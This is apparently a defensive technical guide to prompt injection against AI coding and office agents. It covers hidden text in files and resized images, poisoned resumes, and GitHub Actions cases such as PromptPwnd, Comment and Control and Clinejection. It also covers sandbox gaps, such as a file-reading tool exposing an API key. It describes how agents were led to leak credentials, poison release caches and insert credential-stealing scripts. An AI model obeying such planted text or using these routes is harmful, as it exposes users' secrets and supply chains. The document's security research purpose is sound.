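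Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the eventual fix. Cowork had allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service without checking whose account received the data. According to Anthropic, it now accepts only requests that carry the current session's token, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. This blocks the upload but doesn't stop hidden text in a Word file from reaching the model. Other products may have other ways for hidden instructions to send data out. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a similar attack on Microsoft's agent, which succeeded even with the newer Opus 4.7.

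### Images that change when resized

Converting a document to images isn't completely safe either, because many AI products shrink large images before a model receives them. The resizing program calculates each new pixel from a group of old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who knows the method can adjust the heavily weighted pixels so that text appears in the smaller image while the full-size version still looks harmless.

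Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on Gemini CLI, the coding agent from issue 28575. A user uploaded an image, and the agent resized it without showing the user the result. Resizing revealed text that caused the agent to email the user's calendar data to an attacker through an MCP server run by the automation company Zapier. The server's default configuration approved every tool call automatically, so nobody had a chance to stop the email.

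The researchers' attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on Android, the AI product Genspark and Google's developer tool Vertex AI Studio. Vertex AI Studio was particularly misleading because it kept showing the original image while the model received the smaller one. The Trail of Bits report includes no response from Google or Genspark. The tests date from 2025, so a team that uses one of these products would need to test how it behaves now.

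Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads so that images don't need resizing. If a product must resize an image, the company recommends showing the user the result, even in a command-line tool. It also recommends requiring confirmation for sensitive tool calls, which would have interrupted the calendar attack whatever the image contained. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a presentation of the work at Black Hat Europe, extended the concern to audio conversion and other processing that happens before the model receives a file.

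### Which reading path reveals which text

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested a web page about a fictional council's bin collections that contained six planted instructions. Saxton put one in an HTML comment and another in an image's alternative text, and hid three with page styling. The sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants. They included instructions to run a command, email configuration files and tell the user that a £52 service was free.

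The extractor dropped the instructions in the comment and the alternative text, but the other four reached the model. Saxton queried his system from his phone, through a setup like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent with access to a shell and email. In all three cases, the system gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He checked afterwards for new files, tasks, emails and agents and found none.

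This was one page on one person's home system, so it is better evidence about extraction than about how often models resist. Saxton doesn't rely on the refusals, since the next page will be worded differently. An agent reading raw Markdown from GitHub would usually have received the comment too.

The table compares what each path typically passes on. Individual products differ, so it is a guide to what to test.

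| Hiding technique | Raw source | Text extraction | Page or image as a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Kept in Markdown and HTML | Dropped by many HTML extractors | Absent |
| Text hidden with CSS | Kept; GitHub strips the styling, so its page shows the words | Often kept | Absent |
| Zero-width characters | Kept | Kept unless a cleaning step removes them | Absent |
| White or unpainted PDF text | Present in the drawing instructions | Usually kept | Absent |
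| Altered PDF font table | Present in the font data | Returns the substituted letters | Shows the visible letters |
| Tiny, white or hidden Word text | Kept | Often kept | Absent or unreadable |
| Speaker notes and alternative text | Kept | Depends on the extractor | Absent |
| Text revealed by resizing | Only a pattern of pixels | Absent | Can appear in the smaller image |

A cleaning step for one format may do nothing for another. For example, the pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* can remove hidden HTML and zero-width characters, but it takes a PDF's text straight from the text layer.

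### Hidden text in real resumes

People use these techniques in real job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ. Its detector first looked for text that was tiny, close to the background colour or almost invisible when rendered. A language model then judged whether each passage was an attempt to manipulate screening. The detector flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1 per cent.

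Few of these applicants tried to give the model instructions. The hidden text contained only information in 90.5 per cent of the flagged resumes in one dataset and 95.7 per cent in the other. Most often it was a list of skills, and sometimes it was the employer's job requirements copied word for word. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, presumably to influence keyword searches.

Detectors that look for suspicious instructions are badly suited to such text. The researchers built a test set of 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden manipulation. Two general detectors caught only seven and five of the 100. A third caught 87 but also flagged nearly every honest resume. A hidden list of programming languages reads exactly like a visible one, so the useful check is whether the text appears on the page.

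The researchers call 1 per cent a conservative lower bound, which is slightly too confident. They estimated that 86.1 per cent of the detector's flags were correct. If that holds for the whole collection, about 280 of the 2,030 flags were false alarms and the rate is closer to 0.9 per cent. They also found no hidden text in 100 resumes that two detectors had judged clean, but a sample that small could easily miss hidden text that appears in one resume in a hundred.

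The trend is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the rate was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. The estimated number of manipulated resumes in the newer dataset kept growing because more people applied. The study didn't measure whether the hidden text helped applicants get interviews.

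### Comparing the page with the model's input

The most direct check is to compare what a person sees with what the model receives. It works for both instructions and false claims, and can also find missing text.

The check starts by rendering every page, slide and worksheet as an image, then extracting the visible text with optical character recognition (OCR) or a vision model that has no tools. For an uploaded picture, the check uses the resized version that the model will get, because inspecting the original would miss the attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

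The next step is to record the text that the harness inserts into the context. A hosted product may not show this text, but a team can upload a harmless test file with different marker words in the footer, the speaker notes and other places, and see which ones appear in the answer. Liu and Ming used a four-page file to tell all 16 of their PDF tools apart by differences in what each tool extracted. With a commercial service, such a test gives a good idea of what the extractor reads but may not identify the exact program.

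The next step is to compare the two texts page by page, looking for text that appears in only one of them. Extra text in the model's version may be a hidden instruction, and missing text may be a warning or an exception. Numbers and word order need checking too. If anything differs, the file should be quarantined until someone has reviewed the passage. The agent should receive only the checked text. The original should stay out of its workspace, because the agent might open it with another tool and read something that nobody has checked.

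Zhang and colleagues also built a detector that compares images of the rendered pages with the extracted text. It took about 25 seconds and cost just over a cent per resume, while their rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent. A service that handles thousands of files might use rules on all of them and render only some, at the risk of missing a technique the rules don't cover. A software project that receives a few attachments a week can render every one with little time or expense.

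The check may not finish on long files. The image comparison often timed out on unusually long resumes, which is the main reason the researchers had results from both detectors for only 62,029 of 83,277 files. A project should quarantine any file the check can't finish processing, because otherwise attackers will have a reason to send long ones.

#### False alarms

Many differences are innocent. Li found speaker notes in 71 per cent of a sample of real presentations and hidden text in 7 per cent of Word documents. Accessibility text also causes alarms, because it exists for people who can't see the page. Exempting it would be a mistake, since Li's compliance report had a false approval in an image's alternative text. A reviewer can check that the description matches the image.

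Scanning software often adds an invisible text layer to make a document searchable, so a rule that looks for invisible text could flag the whole document. It is better to compare the text layer with the page image, since most of the words should match. OCR mistakes will still produce small differences, so the reviewer should concentrate on passages missing from the image and on changes to names, numbers and words such as "not".

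The number of false alarms depends on the method and the files. Li's checker flagged 5 of 193 harmless office documents, several of which did contain text that people couldn't see. Liu and Ming's PDF scanner flagged unusual font data in 6.81 per cent of academic papers but only 0.24 per cent of PDFs from the web. Vision models also introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues confirmed 41 of the 85 resumes that only the image comparison had flagged, and in many of the others the model had misclassified visible text as hidden.

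#### Misses

A comparison that ignores word order can miss an attack. Li arranged text boxes on a slide to read "Contractor indemnifies Client", but common extractors returned the sentence with the two parties swapped. Li's own checker allows whole lines to change places to avoid flagging ordinary slides, so it would miss this attack if each box formed its own line.

The rendered version can also differ from what the reviewer sees. Word and LibreOffice may display the same file differently, so a passage could be visible in the program used for the check and hidden in the one the reviewer uses. Li's defence therefore renders uncertain layouts with two programs and reports any disagreement. Software may also read very small or faint text that a person would overlook. If the check counts that text as visible, both versions match and the file passes.

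Even a perfect comparison finds only differences. It would not have flagged Saxton's sixth instruction, which was on the page for anyone to read.

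## Tracing how a hidden instruction can act inside a build pipeline

A search for hidden text will miss some instructions, so a maintainer also needs to know what a missed instruction could do once it reaches the agent. In a build pipeline, the maintainer can learn most of this from the workflow file.

Five questions cover the path from a stranger's text to possible harm:

1. Which event starts the job, and who can cause that event?
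2. Which text from outsiders enters the prompt?
3. Which tools can the agent use without a person's approval?
4. Which secrets and permissions does the job hold?
5. Where does the output go, and who can read it?

A safe answer to one question can make up for a risky answer to another, so it helps to answer all five before changing anything.

### An issue-labelling workflow

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified version of the workflow that labels new issues in OpenAI's codex repository. The workflow has two jobs. The first gives the title and body of a new issue to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asks for a list of suitable labels. The second applies the labels on the list.

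The workflow runs whenever someone opens an issue, which anyone with a GitHub account can do. It calls Codex through an action, which is a reusable workflow component. The Codex action normally runs only for people with write access to the repository, but this workflow allows all users. That is understandable, since a labeller that skipped strangers' issues would be of little use.

Checking who can start a job isn't always enough. Some jobs run on a schedule, so outsiders can't start them, but they still collect issues that outsiders wrote. Google's official example of a scheduled triage workflow had this weakness until Wang and colleagues reported it.

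The workflow pastes the issue's title and body into the prompt next to the maintainers' instructions. Wang and colleagues recommend passing only the issue number and letting the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This separates an outsider's text from the maintainers' instructions, but the model still receives it. In tests by the security company Aikido, described in Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, Claude Code jobs that were open to everyone could almost always leak a privileged token, even when Claude fetched the outsider's text itself. Maintainers should therefore list everything the agent can fetch, including comments, linked pages, changed files and, in some jobs, instruction files from unmerged contributions.

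Choosing labels requires no tools, but Codex is a coding agent and may be able to run commands without approval unless the workflow prevents it. By default, the Codex action removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner. Daelman considers a Codex job vulnerable only if maintainers have turned off both this protection and the check on who can start the job. Wang and colleagues count the example as vulnerable with only the check turned off, because a stranger can still influence what the agent does. These assessments are compatible, since Daelman is mainly concerned with stolen secrets and Wang's team also counts a manipulated label.

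Tool names can be misleading. For example, Microsoft found that Claude Code's file reader could access a key that the sandbox kept from its shell.

The first job needs a key for OpenAI's service, and the second needs a token that can edit issues. Using two jobs is a good design if the maintainers give each one only what it needs, because the agent then never receives the token.

The second job reads the agent's answer and runs a GitHub command for each label in it. A stranger who can influence the answer can therefore choose the labels, even if the agent has no tools. Wang and colleagues call this path "prompt-to-script", and call attacks through the agent's own tools "prompt-to-agent".

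A wrong label is usually a nuisance, but some projects use labels as permissions. For instance, a workflow may run only on issues that a maintainer has labelled as safe. If the labelling agent can apply the same label, a stranger may be able to get it applied without a maintainer's approval. The second job should therefore accept only labels from a fixed list, and the list should leave out any label that grants permission.

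### Tracing thousands of workflows

Wang and colleagues also wrote a program that automates much of this work. It follows outsiders' text from the event into the prompt, and from the model's answer into later scripts, then checks whether anything stops an outsider from starting the job. They ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It reported 519 as vulnerable, and the researchers judged 496 of these exploitable after reviewing them by hand. In 429 cases, the outsider's text came from an issue's title or body.

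These are open paths rather than successful attacks, and the figure doesn't measure how often a model would follow an instruction. In the study, 391 of the workflows could change something on GitHub, such as a label or comment, and 307 could run a shell command or another tool.

Most of the paths went through the model's answer, so a maintainer who checked only the agent's tools would have missed them. The prompt-to-script pattern appeared in 419 cases and the prompt-to-agent pattern in 103, with 26 workflows containing both.

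The other four scanners in the comparison, which included Aikido's published rules, found none of the 419 prompt-to-script cases because they stopped tracing the text once it reached the prompt. The comparison favours the researchers' own program, since they scored every scanner on cases that their program had found. When they checked 400 reports that only the other scanners had produced, they found 13 real vulnerabilities that their program had missed.

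The actions' default settings seem to matter a lot. The table lists the researchers' counts for four widely used actions alongside the default limits on who can start them.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed vulnerable | Default limit on who can start it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 5,212 | 13 | People with write access |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 492 | 14 | People with write access |
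| Gemini CLI (Google) | 244 | 31 | None originally |
| AI Inference (GitHub) | 795 | 393 | None |

About half of the AI Inference workflows were vulnerable, compared with one in 400 of the Claude Code workflows. The default probably explains only part of this difference. AI Inference is a simple way to get text from a model, so projects may use it more often to summarise strangers' issues. Copying may also contribute, since seven of the 26 vulnerable workflows whose maintainers responded to the researchers were named summary.yml, which suggests that they came from a common example.

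Few maintainers add their own checks to a workflow. In 881 workflows, text from outsiders could reach a prompt and then something sensitive. Only 56 of these had an effective check in the workflow itself, while an action's built-in check protected 335. Wang and colleagues didn't count warnings in the prompt as checks. Built-in checks are also rare, since only 21 of the 1,033 actions they examined could restrict who starts the AI.

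### PromptPwnd

Aikido drew attention to these workflows in December 2025, under the name PromptPwnd. Its main example was the triage workflow in Google's Gemini CLI repository.

Before putting the issue's title and body in the prompt, the workflow stored them in environment variables, which are named values that programs on the runner can read. This is a standard defence against an older attack, in which someone writes an issue title that the shell runs as a command. As Daelman points out, it doesn't help against prompt injection, because the model still receives the attacker's words.

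The agent could use only four shell commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on an issue. The job also held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token, and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. An agent that can read these secrets can publish them by editing a public issue, even though the commands look harmless for a triage agent.

In Aikido's test, the researchers wrote an issue containing a passage that posed as an extra instruction from the project, and Gemini put the API key and the GitHub token in the issue body. The leak needed no connection to an outside server, so a firewall that blocked everything except GitHub would not have stopped it.

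Aikido ran the test in a private copy of the repository with test credentials and accessed no valid Google tokens. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. The test shows that the path worked from start to finish, but it isn't evidence that anyone used the path against Google.

Aikido also says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. It doesn't name them, so outsiders can't easily check the count, and it sells a product that detects the problem. Daelman adds that only some of the affected workflows have a confirmed path to exploitation, and that some can be started only by collaborators. The figure suggests that large companies made the same mistake, but it doesn't mean that five of them lost secrets.

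### Comment and Control

A few months later, researchers showed that similar attacks worked on agents from three vendors. Guan (2026) describes the tests in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, and ran most of them with colleagues from Johns Hopkins University. The name is a pun on "command and control", the usual term for the outside server through which an attacker directs hijacked machines. In these attacks, GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen credentials.

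The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It put the pull request's title into the prompt and placed no limits on Claude's tools. Guan wrote instructions in the title, and Claude reported the job's credentials in its review as a security finding. The action then posted the review as a comment on the pull request. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, where maintainers may not expect secrets to leak.

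The group then tested Google's Gemini CLI action. They put instructions in an issue's title and comments that got Gemini to post its own API key as a public comment.

Anyone can open a pull request on a public repository, but this doesn't always expose its secrets. Strangers usually contribute from a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account, and Guan notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by pull requests from forks. Some repositories use a different trigger that supplies the secrets, so a maintainer needs to check which trigger the workflow uses. Workflows started by issues don't have this protection because they run in the project's own repository.

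#### The Copilot case

GitHub's Copilot agent was the third target, and the only one attacked with hidden text. The issue looked like an innocent debugging request, but it contained instructions in an HTML comment. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* notes that the victim had to assign the issue to Copilot by hand, whereas the other two attacks started automatically.

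Requiring a person to start the agent is normally a useful safeguard, but in this case the person would have approved a request without seeing all of it.

GitHub had also removed credentials from the shell's environment, set up scanning of commits for secrets and restricted network access, but the attack got past all three protections. Copilot committed a file containing four credentials and opened a pull request, from which the attacker could download the file. An agent that writes code has to be able to open pull requests, so maintainers can't block them without making the agent useless, but they can keep credentials and other valuable data out of the job.

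Guan's result seems to conflict with GitHub's statement that it removes HTML comments before passing issues to its cloud agent. GitHub may have added this filter after the test. If the filter works as described, the same issue should now reach Copilot without the hidden instructions.

#### How the vendors responded

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them, but they differed in how seriously they treated them. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. It blocked one command and changed its documentation. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the documentation now warns that the action isn't hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. It also advises projects to require a maintainer's approval before workflows run for outside contributors. This would give the maintainer a chance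 to notice a malicious title, but it wouldn't help with instructions the maintainer can't see.

Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek the company had responded by adding protective instructions to the system prompt, without changing the agent's tools. GitHub first closed the report, saying it already knew about the issue and couldn't reproduce the attack. It reopened it when Guan sent more evidence, and paid $500 in March 2026. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its architecture and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further.

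Guan argues that Anthropic's and Google's changes don't fix the underlying problem. The answers to the five questions support this view, because outsiders' text still reaches an agent that has powerful tools and valuable secrets. But he didn't attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so his view that the attack would still work with different wording is untested.

When Lyons reported the story in April 2026, none of the companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They didn't answer her questions either. Guan said he knew some users were still on vulnerable versions. These users might get no warning, because security tools often rely on CVEs to find outdated software.

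Individual projects sometimes get a CVE. For example, the maintainers of nnUNet and xtuner fixed workflows that Wang and colleagues had reported, and each case received a CVE number. Each CVE covers only one repository's workflow, so other projects with the same mistake would still have to find it themselves.

### Clinejection

The Cline case is the closest of these to a complete attack, because it ended with software that people installed. Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in code editors and on the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code triaged new issues. Security researcher Adnan Khan found a route from this workflow to Cline's releases and described it in *Clinejection*.

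Anyone could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the issue's title went into the prompt. Claude could use a shell, write files and access the web. This setup was alarming, but the job itself held little of value. The maintainers had restricted the GitHub token, so the only secret directly at risk seemed to be an Anthropic API key.

The larger risk came from the cache, where GitHub's pipeline stores files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs can reuse them. The triage job could write to the same cache that Cline's nightly release job read. An attacker who controlled the triage job could replace the stored packages and wait for the release job to run them. The release job held the credentials for publishing Cline to two editor extension stores and to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

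The credentials were meant for nightly test versions, but they also worked for normal releases because the extension stores tie a credential to the publisher and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release. Cline required a maintainer's approval before its production workflow ran, but someone with the credentials could publish without that workflow.

To find such a route, a maintainer has to look beyond the secrets in the agent's own job. The answer to the fourth question should also include anything that the job can write and a more powerful job later trusts, such as a cache, a stored build file or a branch.

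#### What Khan tested and what an attacker did

Khan reproduced the first step in a copy of the repository, using his own API key. In every attempt, a title that disguised its purpose but contained no hidden text made Claude install a package Khan had chosen. He didn't report running the rest of the chain against Cline, although he had used the same cache technique successfully in other projects.

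He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. After more than five weeks without a useful reply, he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow the same day and stopped using the cache in the jobs that handle publishing credentials.

By then, someone else had probably found the route. Khan noticed that several nightly release jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February, with traces typical of a cache-poisoning tool he had published. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working Cline credentials. He passed the warning on to Cline, which replied that it had replaced all of the credentials.

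Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still active to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but the package included a new script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the release was available for about eight hours.

SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token. But Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* goes further and concludes that the attacker had spotted Khan's public test before Khan published his findings. Khan himself only presumes that the same person exploited the flaw.

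The failed jobs and the email make the triage workflow the most likely starting point, but Cline has confirmed only that someone used an exposed token to publish the release. The case is strong evidence that a stolen publishing token can affect many users, and somewhat weaker evidence that a prompt injection led to the theft.

### A documentation bot that opened a poisoned pull request

An agent can do harm without leaking a secret. While looking at attacks on public repositories, Microsoft found a documentation project whose bot tried to resolve new issues automatically. The bot could search the repository, read files and open pull requests.

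Someone opened an issue that appeared to ask for diagnostic telemetry (data about how software is running). It contained instructions for the bot on which heading to look for, what to add to the file and when to open a pull request. The bot followed them and added an invisible image element containing a script. If the project had published the change, the script would have run in visitors' browsers and sent the attacker the session tokens that kept those visitors logged in.

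A maintainer who checked only for exposed secrets might have considered this bot safe. The bot may also have passed the Agents Rule of Two, since it handled untrusted text and could make changes but had no obvious access to anything sensitive. The result depends on whether the maintainer counts the documentation itself as a sensitive system.

The pull request still had to be merged, so a careful reviewer could have stopped the attack. But it came from the project's own bot, which might have made it look more trustworthy than one from a stranger. Merging the bot's work automatically would have removed this last check.

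The attack happened in a fork of a major project, and Microsoft believes the person was testing what worked before using or reporting it. The bot followed the instructions, but there is no sign that the script reached the original project's visitors.

### An agent with a developer's permissions

Tracing a hidden instruction is harder when a developer runs the agent, because no workflow file lists what the agent can reach. For example, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports a flaw in the official MCP server that connects agents to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for storing code and running pipelines. Hidden instructions in a pull request could make an agent use the developer's permissions to access sensitive information.

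Rankiteo's *Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Agents* attributes the discovery to the company Manifold Security and describes the attack. The attacker puts an HTML comment in a pull request's description, and the MCP server passes it to the agent when the developer asks for a review. The agent can then approve the pull request, start pipelines in unrelated projects and copy confidential wiki pages into a comment that the attacker can read.

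The attacker needs access to only one project, because the agent can reach every project the developer can. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the developer's full account in place of the compiler's licence. To answer the fourth question, a team has to list the repositories, pipelines and documents that the developer's account can open, including those unrelated to the review.

The developer's presence doesn't necessarily make this safer. They can refuse a request to open a confidential page only if the harness asks before making the call. They would also need to recognise that the review doesn't require reading this page, and they can't see the text in the pull request that prompted the call.

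## Checking that every tool is confined

A workflow file shows which tools an agent has and which secrets its job holds, but not whether the limits on those tools cover every way of reaching a secret. An agent can have a well-built sandbox around its shell and still leak a key through another tool, as Microsoft's researchers found in the GitHub action that runs Claude Code.

### A confined shell and an unconfined file reader

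Anthropic had built protections against text from strangers into the action. According to Microsoft, it can run shell commands in Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox, and remove secrets from the environment variables those commands receive. The removal turns on automatically when a workflow lets people without write access start the agent, so a stranger who got Claude to print the shell's environment variables would not have found a key.

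Anthropic had removed the Anthropic API key from the shell, but Claude could still get it through Read, a file-reading tool that ran inside the harness's own process. The harness had the key in its environment variables because it needs the key to call the model. Linux makes a process's environment variables available as a file, and Read could open that file.

Microsoft tested this in a lab workflow with secret removal switched on. Instructions that a stranger could put in an issue made Claude open the file, and the key appeared in the output. Depending on the workflow, the agent could then have sent the key out in an issue comment, a web request or the job's log. Claude usually avoids printing credentials, and GitHub's scanner masks text that looks like a known type of key, but the instructions got past both safeguards. These safeguards may stop accidental leaks, but they don't limit what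 the tool can read.

The researchers reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic mitigated it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks Read from opening some sensitive system files regardless of the workflow's settings.

The people who found the flaw first had an AI model probe the running action from outside for an hour, which turned up nothing they could use. They succeeded after giving a model the code of the action and of the toolkit it is built on, and directing the analysis themselves. Testing from outside can miss a gap that becomes fairly obvious once someone asks where each tool runs.

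#### Why the fix is narrow

The new version closes the route that Microsoft demonstrated, but Read still runs inside the harness process, which holds the key. Safety now depends on whether Anthropic has listed every file that could reveal a secret, and whether every other tool in that process blocks access to the same files.

Omissions from a list of forbidden files tend to go unnoticed, because the agent can read the omitted file and everything appears to work. Leaving a file off a list of permitted files is annoying, but people find the mistake much sooner because the agent gets an error and a user will probably complain.

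A broader fix would move Read into the same sandbox as the shell. Microsoft notes that the environment Read could inspect would then not have contained the key. Maintainers can't make this change themselves, but they can sometimes remove the secret from the job.

### Every route to every secret

The general principle is complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. The web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* states it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." An object can be a file, a credential or anything else that needs protection. Claude Code's action controlled the shell's access to the key but not the Read tool's, so the key was not protected.

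*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems, whose designers have worked on confining programs for decades. It uses three criteria from that field. A controlled program must be unable to bypass the check or change it, and other people must be able to verify that the check works. Rules written in a prompt meet none of these criteria.

The researchers then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that access checks applied to individual tools rather than to the whole process. For example, when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell. In Microsoft's case, by contrast, the shell was the better protected of the two. The experiments tested whether a boundary held, not how often an attack would succeed.

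### When both controls work as documented

A developer who wants to keep an agent away from a file usually has two controls: the harness's permission rules and the sandbox. Developers may naturally assume that the sandbox catches whatever the rules miss.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. The Read tool and WebFetch, which retrieves web pages, follow the permission rules instead. Forbidding a file in the sandbox settings therefore doesn't stop Read from opening it, and the sandbox's list of permitted web domains doesn't limit WebFetch.

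If a developer blocks a password file only in the sandbox settings, shell commands can't open it, but the agent's Read tool may be able to. If the developer uses only a permission rule instead, Read can't open the file, but a program that the agent starts through the shell may still open it under a name the rule doesn't match. Each control works as documented, but using only one can leave the passwords exposed. The University of Vermont warns its users about this in its guidance on Claude Code.

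Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the developer also has to turn it on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses and found that only Codex CLI and Cursor enabled a sandbox by default. Both could offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in Visual Studio Code left the choice to the user, and OpenCode had no sandbox. Vendors may have changed these settings since, so a team should check the version it runs.

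### Where else gaps appear

The simplest gap is a difference in how two built-in tools are confined. Other gaps involve programs that few people think of as tools, or steps that happen before the agent does anything.

#### Helper programs

Besides running the model's commands, a harness starts programs of its own. These include hooks (scripts that run automatically at fixed points, such as before each tool call), local MCP servers, and the language servers that analyse code. According to Anthropic's documentation, hooks, MCP servers and plugin monitors run unconstrained on the host, outside the sandbox for shell commands.

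This matters most when a helper holds its own credentials. The MCP server for Azure DevOps, for instance, could reach every project the developer could. A sandbox around the shell would not have limited this access because the requests never went through the shell.

Software that the harness calls for routine work can cause the same problem. A vulnerability record on the security company Intruder's site describes a flaw in how Claude Code handled working copies of a Git repository, which let a malicious repository overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside the macOS sandbox. The user had to download the repository and run Claude Code on it, which is normal with unfamiliar code. The flaw affected versions from 2.1.38 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163.

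Anthropic says its sandbox software can confine any process, including a whole agent or an MCP server, although Claude Code uses it for the shell.

#### Configuration that loads before the sandbox

A harness reads its settings when it starts. If some of them come from the project folder, and the folder contains a stranger's pull request, the stranger can influence the harness before any sandbox exists.

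Gemini CLI had a flaw, CVE-2026-12537, that let a crafted settings file run code on the host before the sandbox started. The code that launches the sandbox's container used values from that file in an operating-system command without first making them safe. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official record filed by Google Cloud, lists the flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.

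According to Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded its settings when it ran in headless mode, meaning without a person at the keyboard. A workflow that reviewed pull requests from outsiders could therefore load an outsider's settings. The attack didn't require the model to read or follow anything, so neither a filter for hidden text nor a more cautious model would have prevented it.

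Google published the advisory on 24 April 2026. Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of the GitHub action fix the flaw. The flaw had no CVE number when The Hacker News (2026) reported it, and the official CVE record appeared on 24 June. That day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note to the record listing no known exploitation.

The advisory also covers a second flaw, in the mode that approves all tool calls automatically. Maintainers could list the shell commands they considered safe, but in this mode Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list, so permitting one harmless command in effect permitted any command.

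Both fixes can disrupt existing workflows. Gemini CLI now ignores a project's settings until a maintainer marks the folder as trusted, and OSV's copy of the advisory warns that some workflows may fail silently because Gemini CLI now enforces the list of commands. A maintainer in a hurry might mark the folder as trusted just to get the job running again, which would bring back much of the original risk if the job handles strangers' pull requests. Google tells maintainers of such workflows to follow its hardening guide before they change the trust setting.

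*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two similar problems in Claude Code, both of which could cause harm before the user answered its prompt asking whether to trust a project. Versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code too early, and versions before 2.0.65 let a malicious repository obtain data such as API keys.

#### Approved web addresses

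An agent restricted to a few well-known websites can still read text written by an attacker, because many of those sites let anyone publish. Claude Code's WebFetch tool was approved in advance to fetch pages from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-54316, says the approval covered the whole domain, including repositories that an attacker controlled. WebFetch could open these without asking the user, even if the user had restricted which tools the agent could use.

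An agent can leak data by fetching files, because the server can record the requests. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker who could make the agent request particular files could use the counts to receive a file, an environment variable or the output of a command. Anthropic confirmed the flaw in its advisory of 17 June, reproduced in GitLab's *Claude Code* (2026), and said that exploiting it reliably required getting untrusted text into Claude's context. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

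The flaw was rated moderate, at 6 out of 10, partly because of that condition. The condition is already met when an agent reads strangers' issues, so projects with such an agent should treat the flaw as more than moderate.

Data also left through approved services in the Cowork attack and the Comment and Control attack. A list of approved domains can't prevent this when the attacker has an account on one of them. The check has to consider which account, repository or page the data is going to.

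#### Approval that removes the sandbox

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that approving a command in advance with a permission rule can also switch off the sandbox that would otherwise have contained it.

### How large the gap can be

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, tried to measure the gap in one real setup, where he uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the source files contain unpublished or licensed models, so their contents must not reach the agent and leave the machine in its transcript. The compiler still has to read them to build the program.

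Roy listed fifteen ways in which the contents of a protected file could reach the agent, then worked out which controls covered each one.

| Covered by | Routes |
|---|---:|
| Both permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The sandbox covered more of the fifteen routes than the permission rules did, but both were needed. The sandbox missed only one route that the permission rules covered, the agent's built-in file reader, which is the same kind of tool as in Microsoft's case. The agent also ran in a container, which covered none of the routes because the protected files were inside it.

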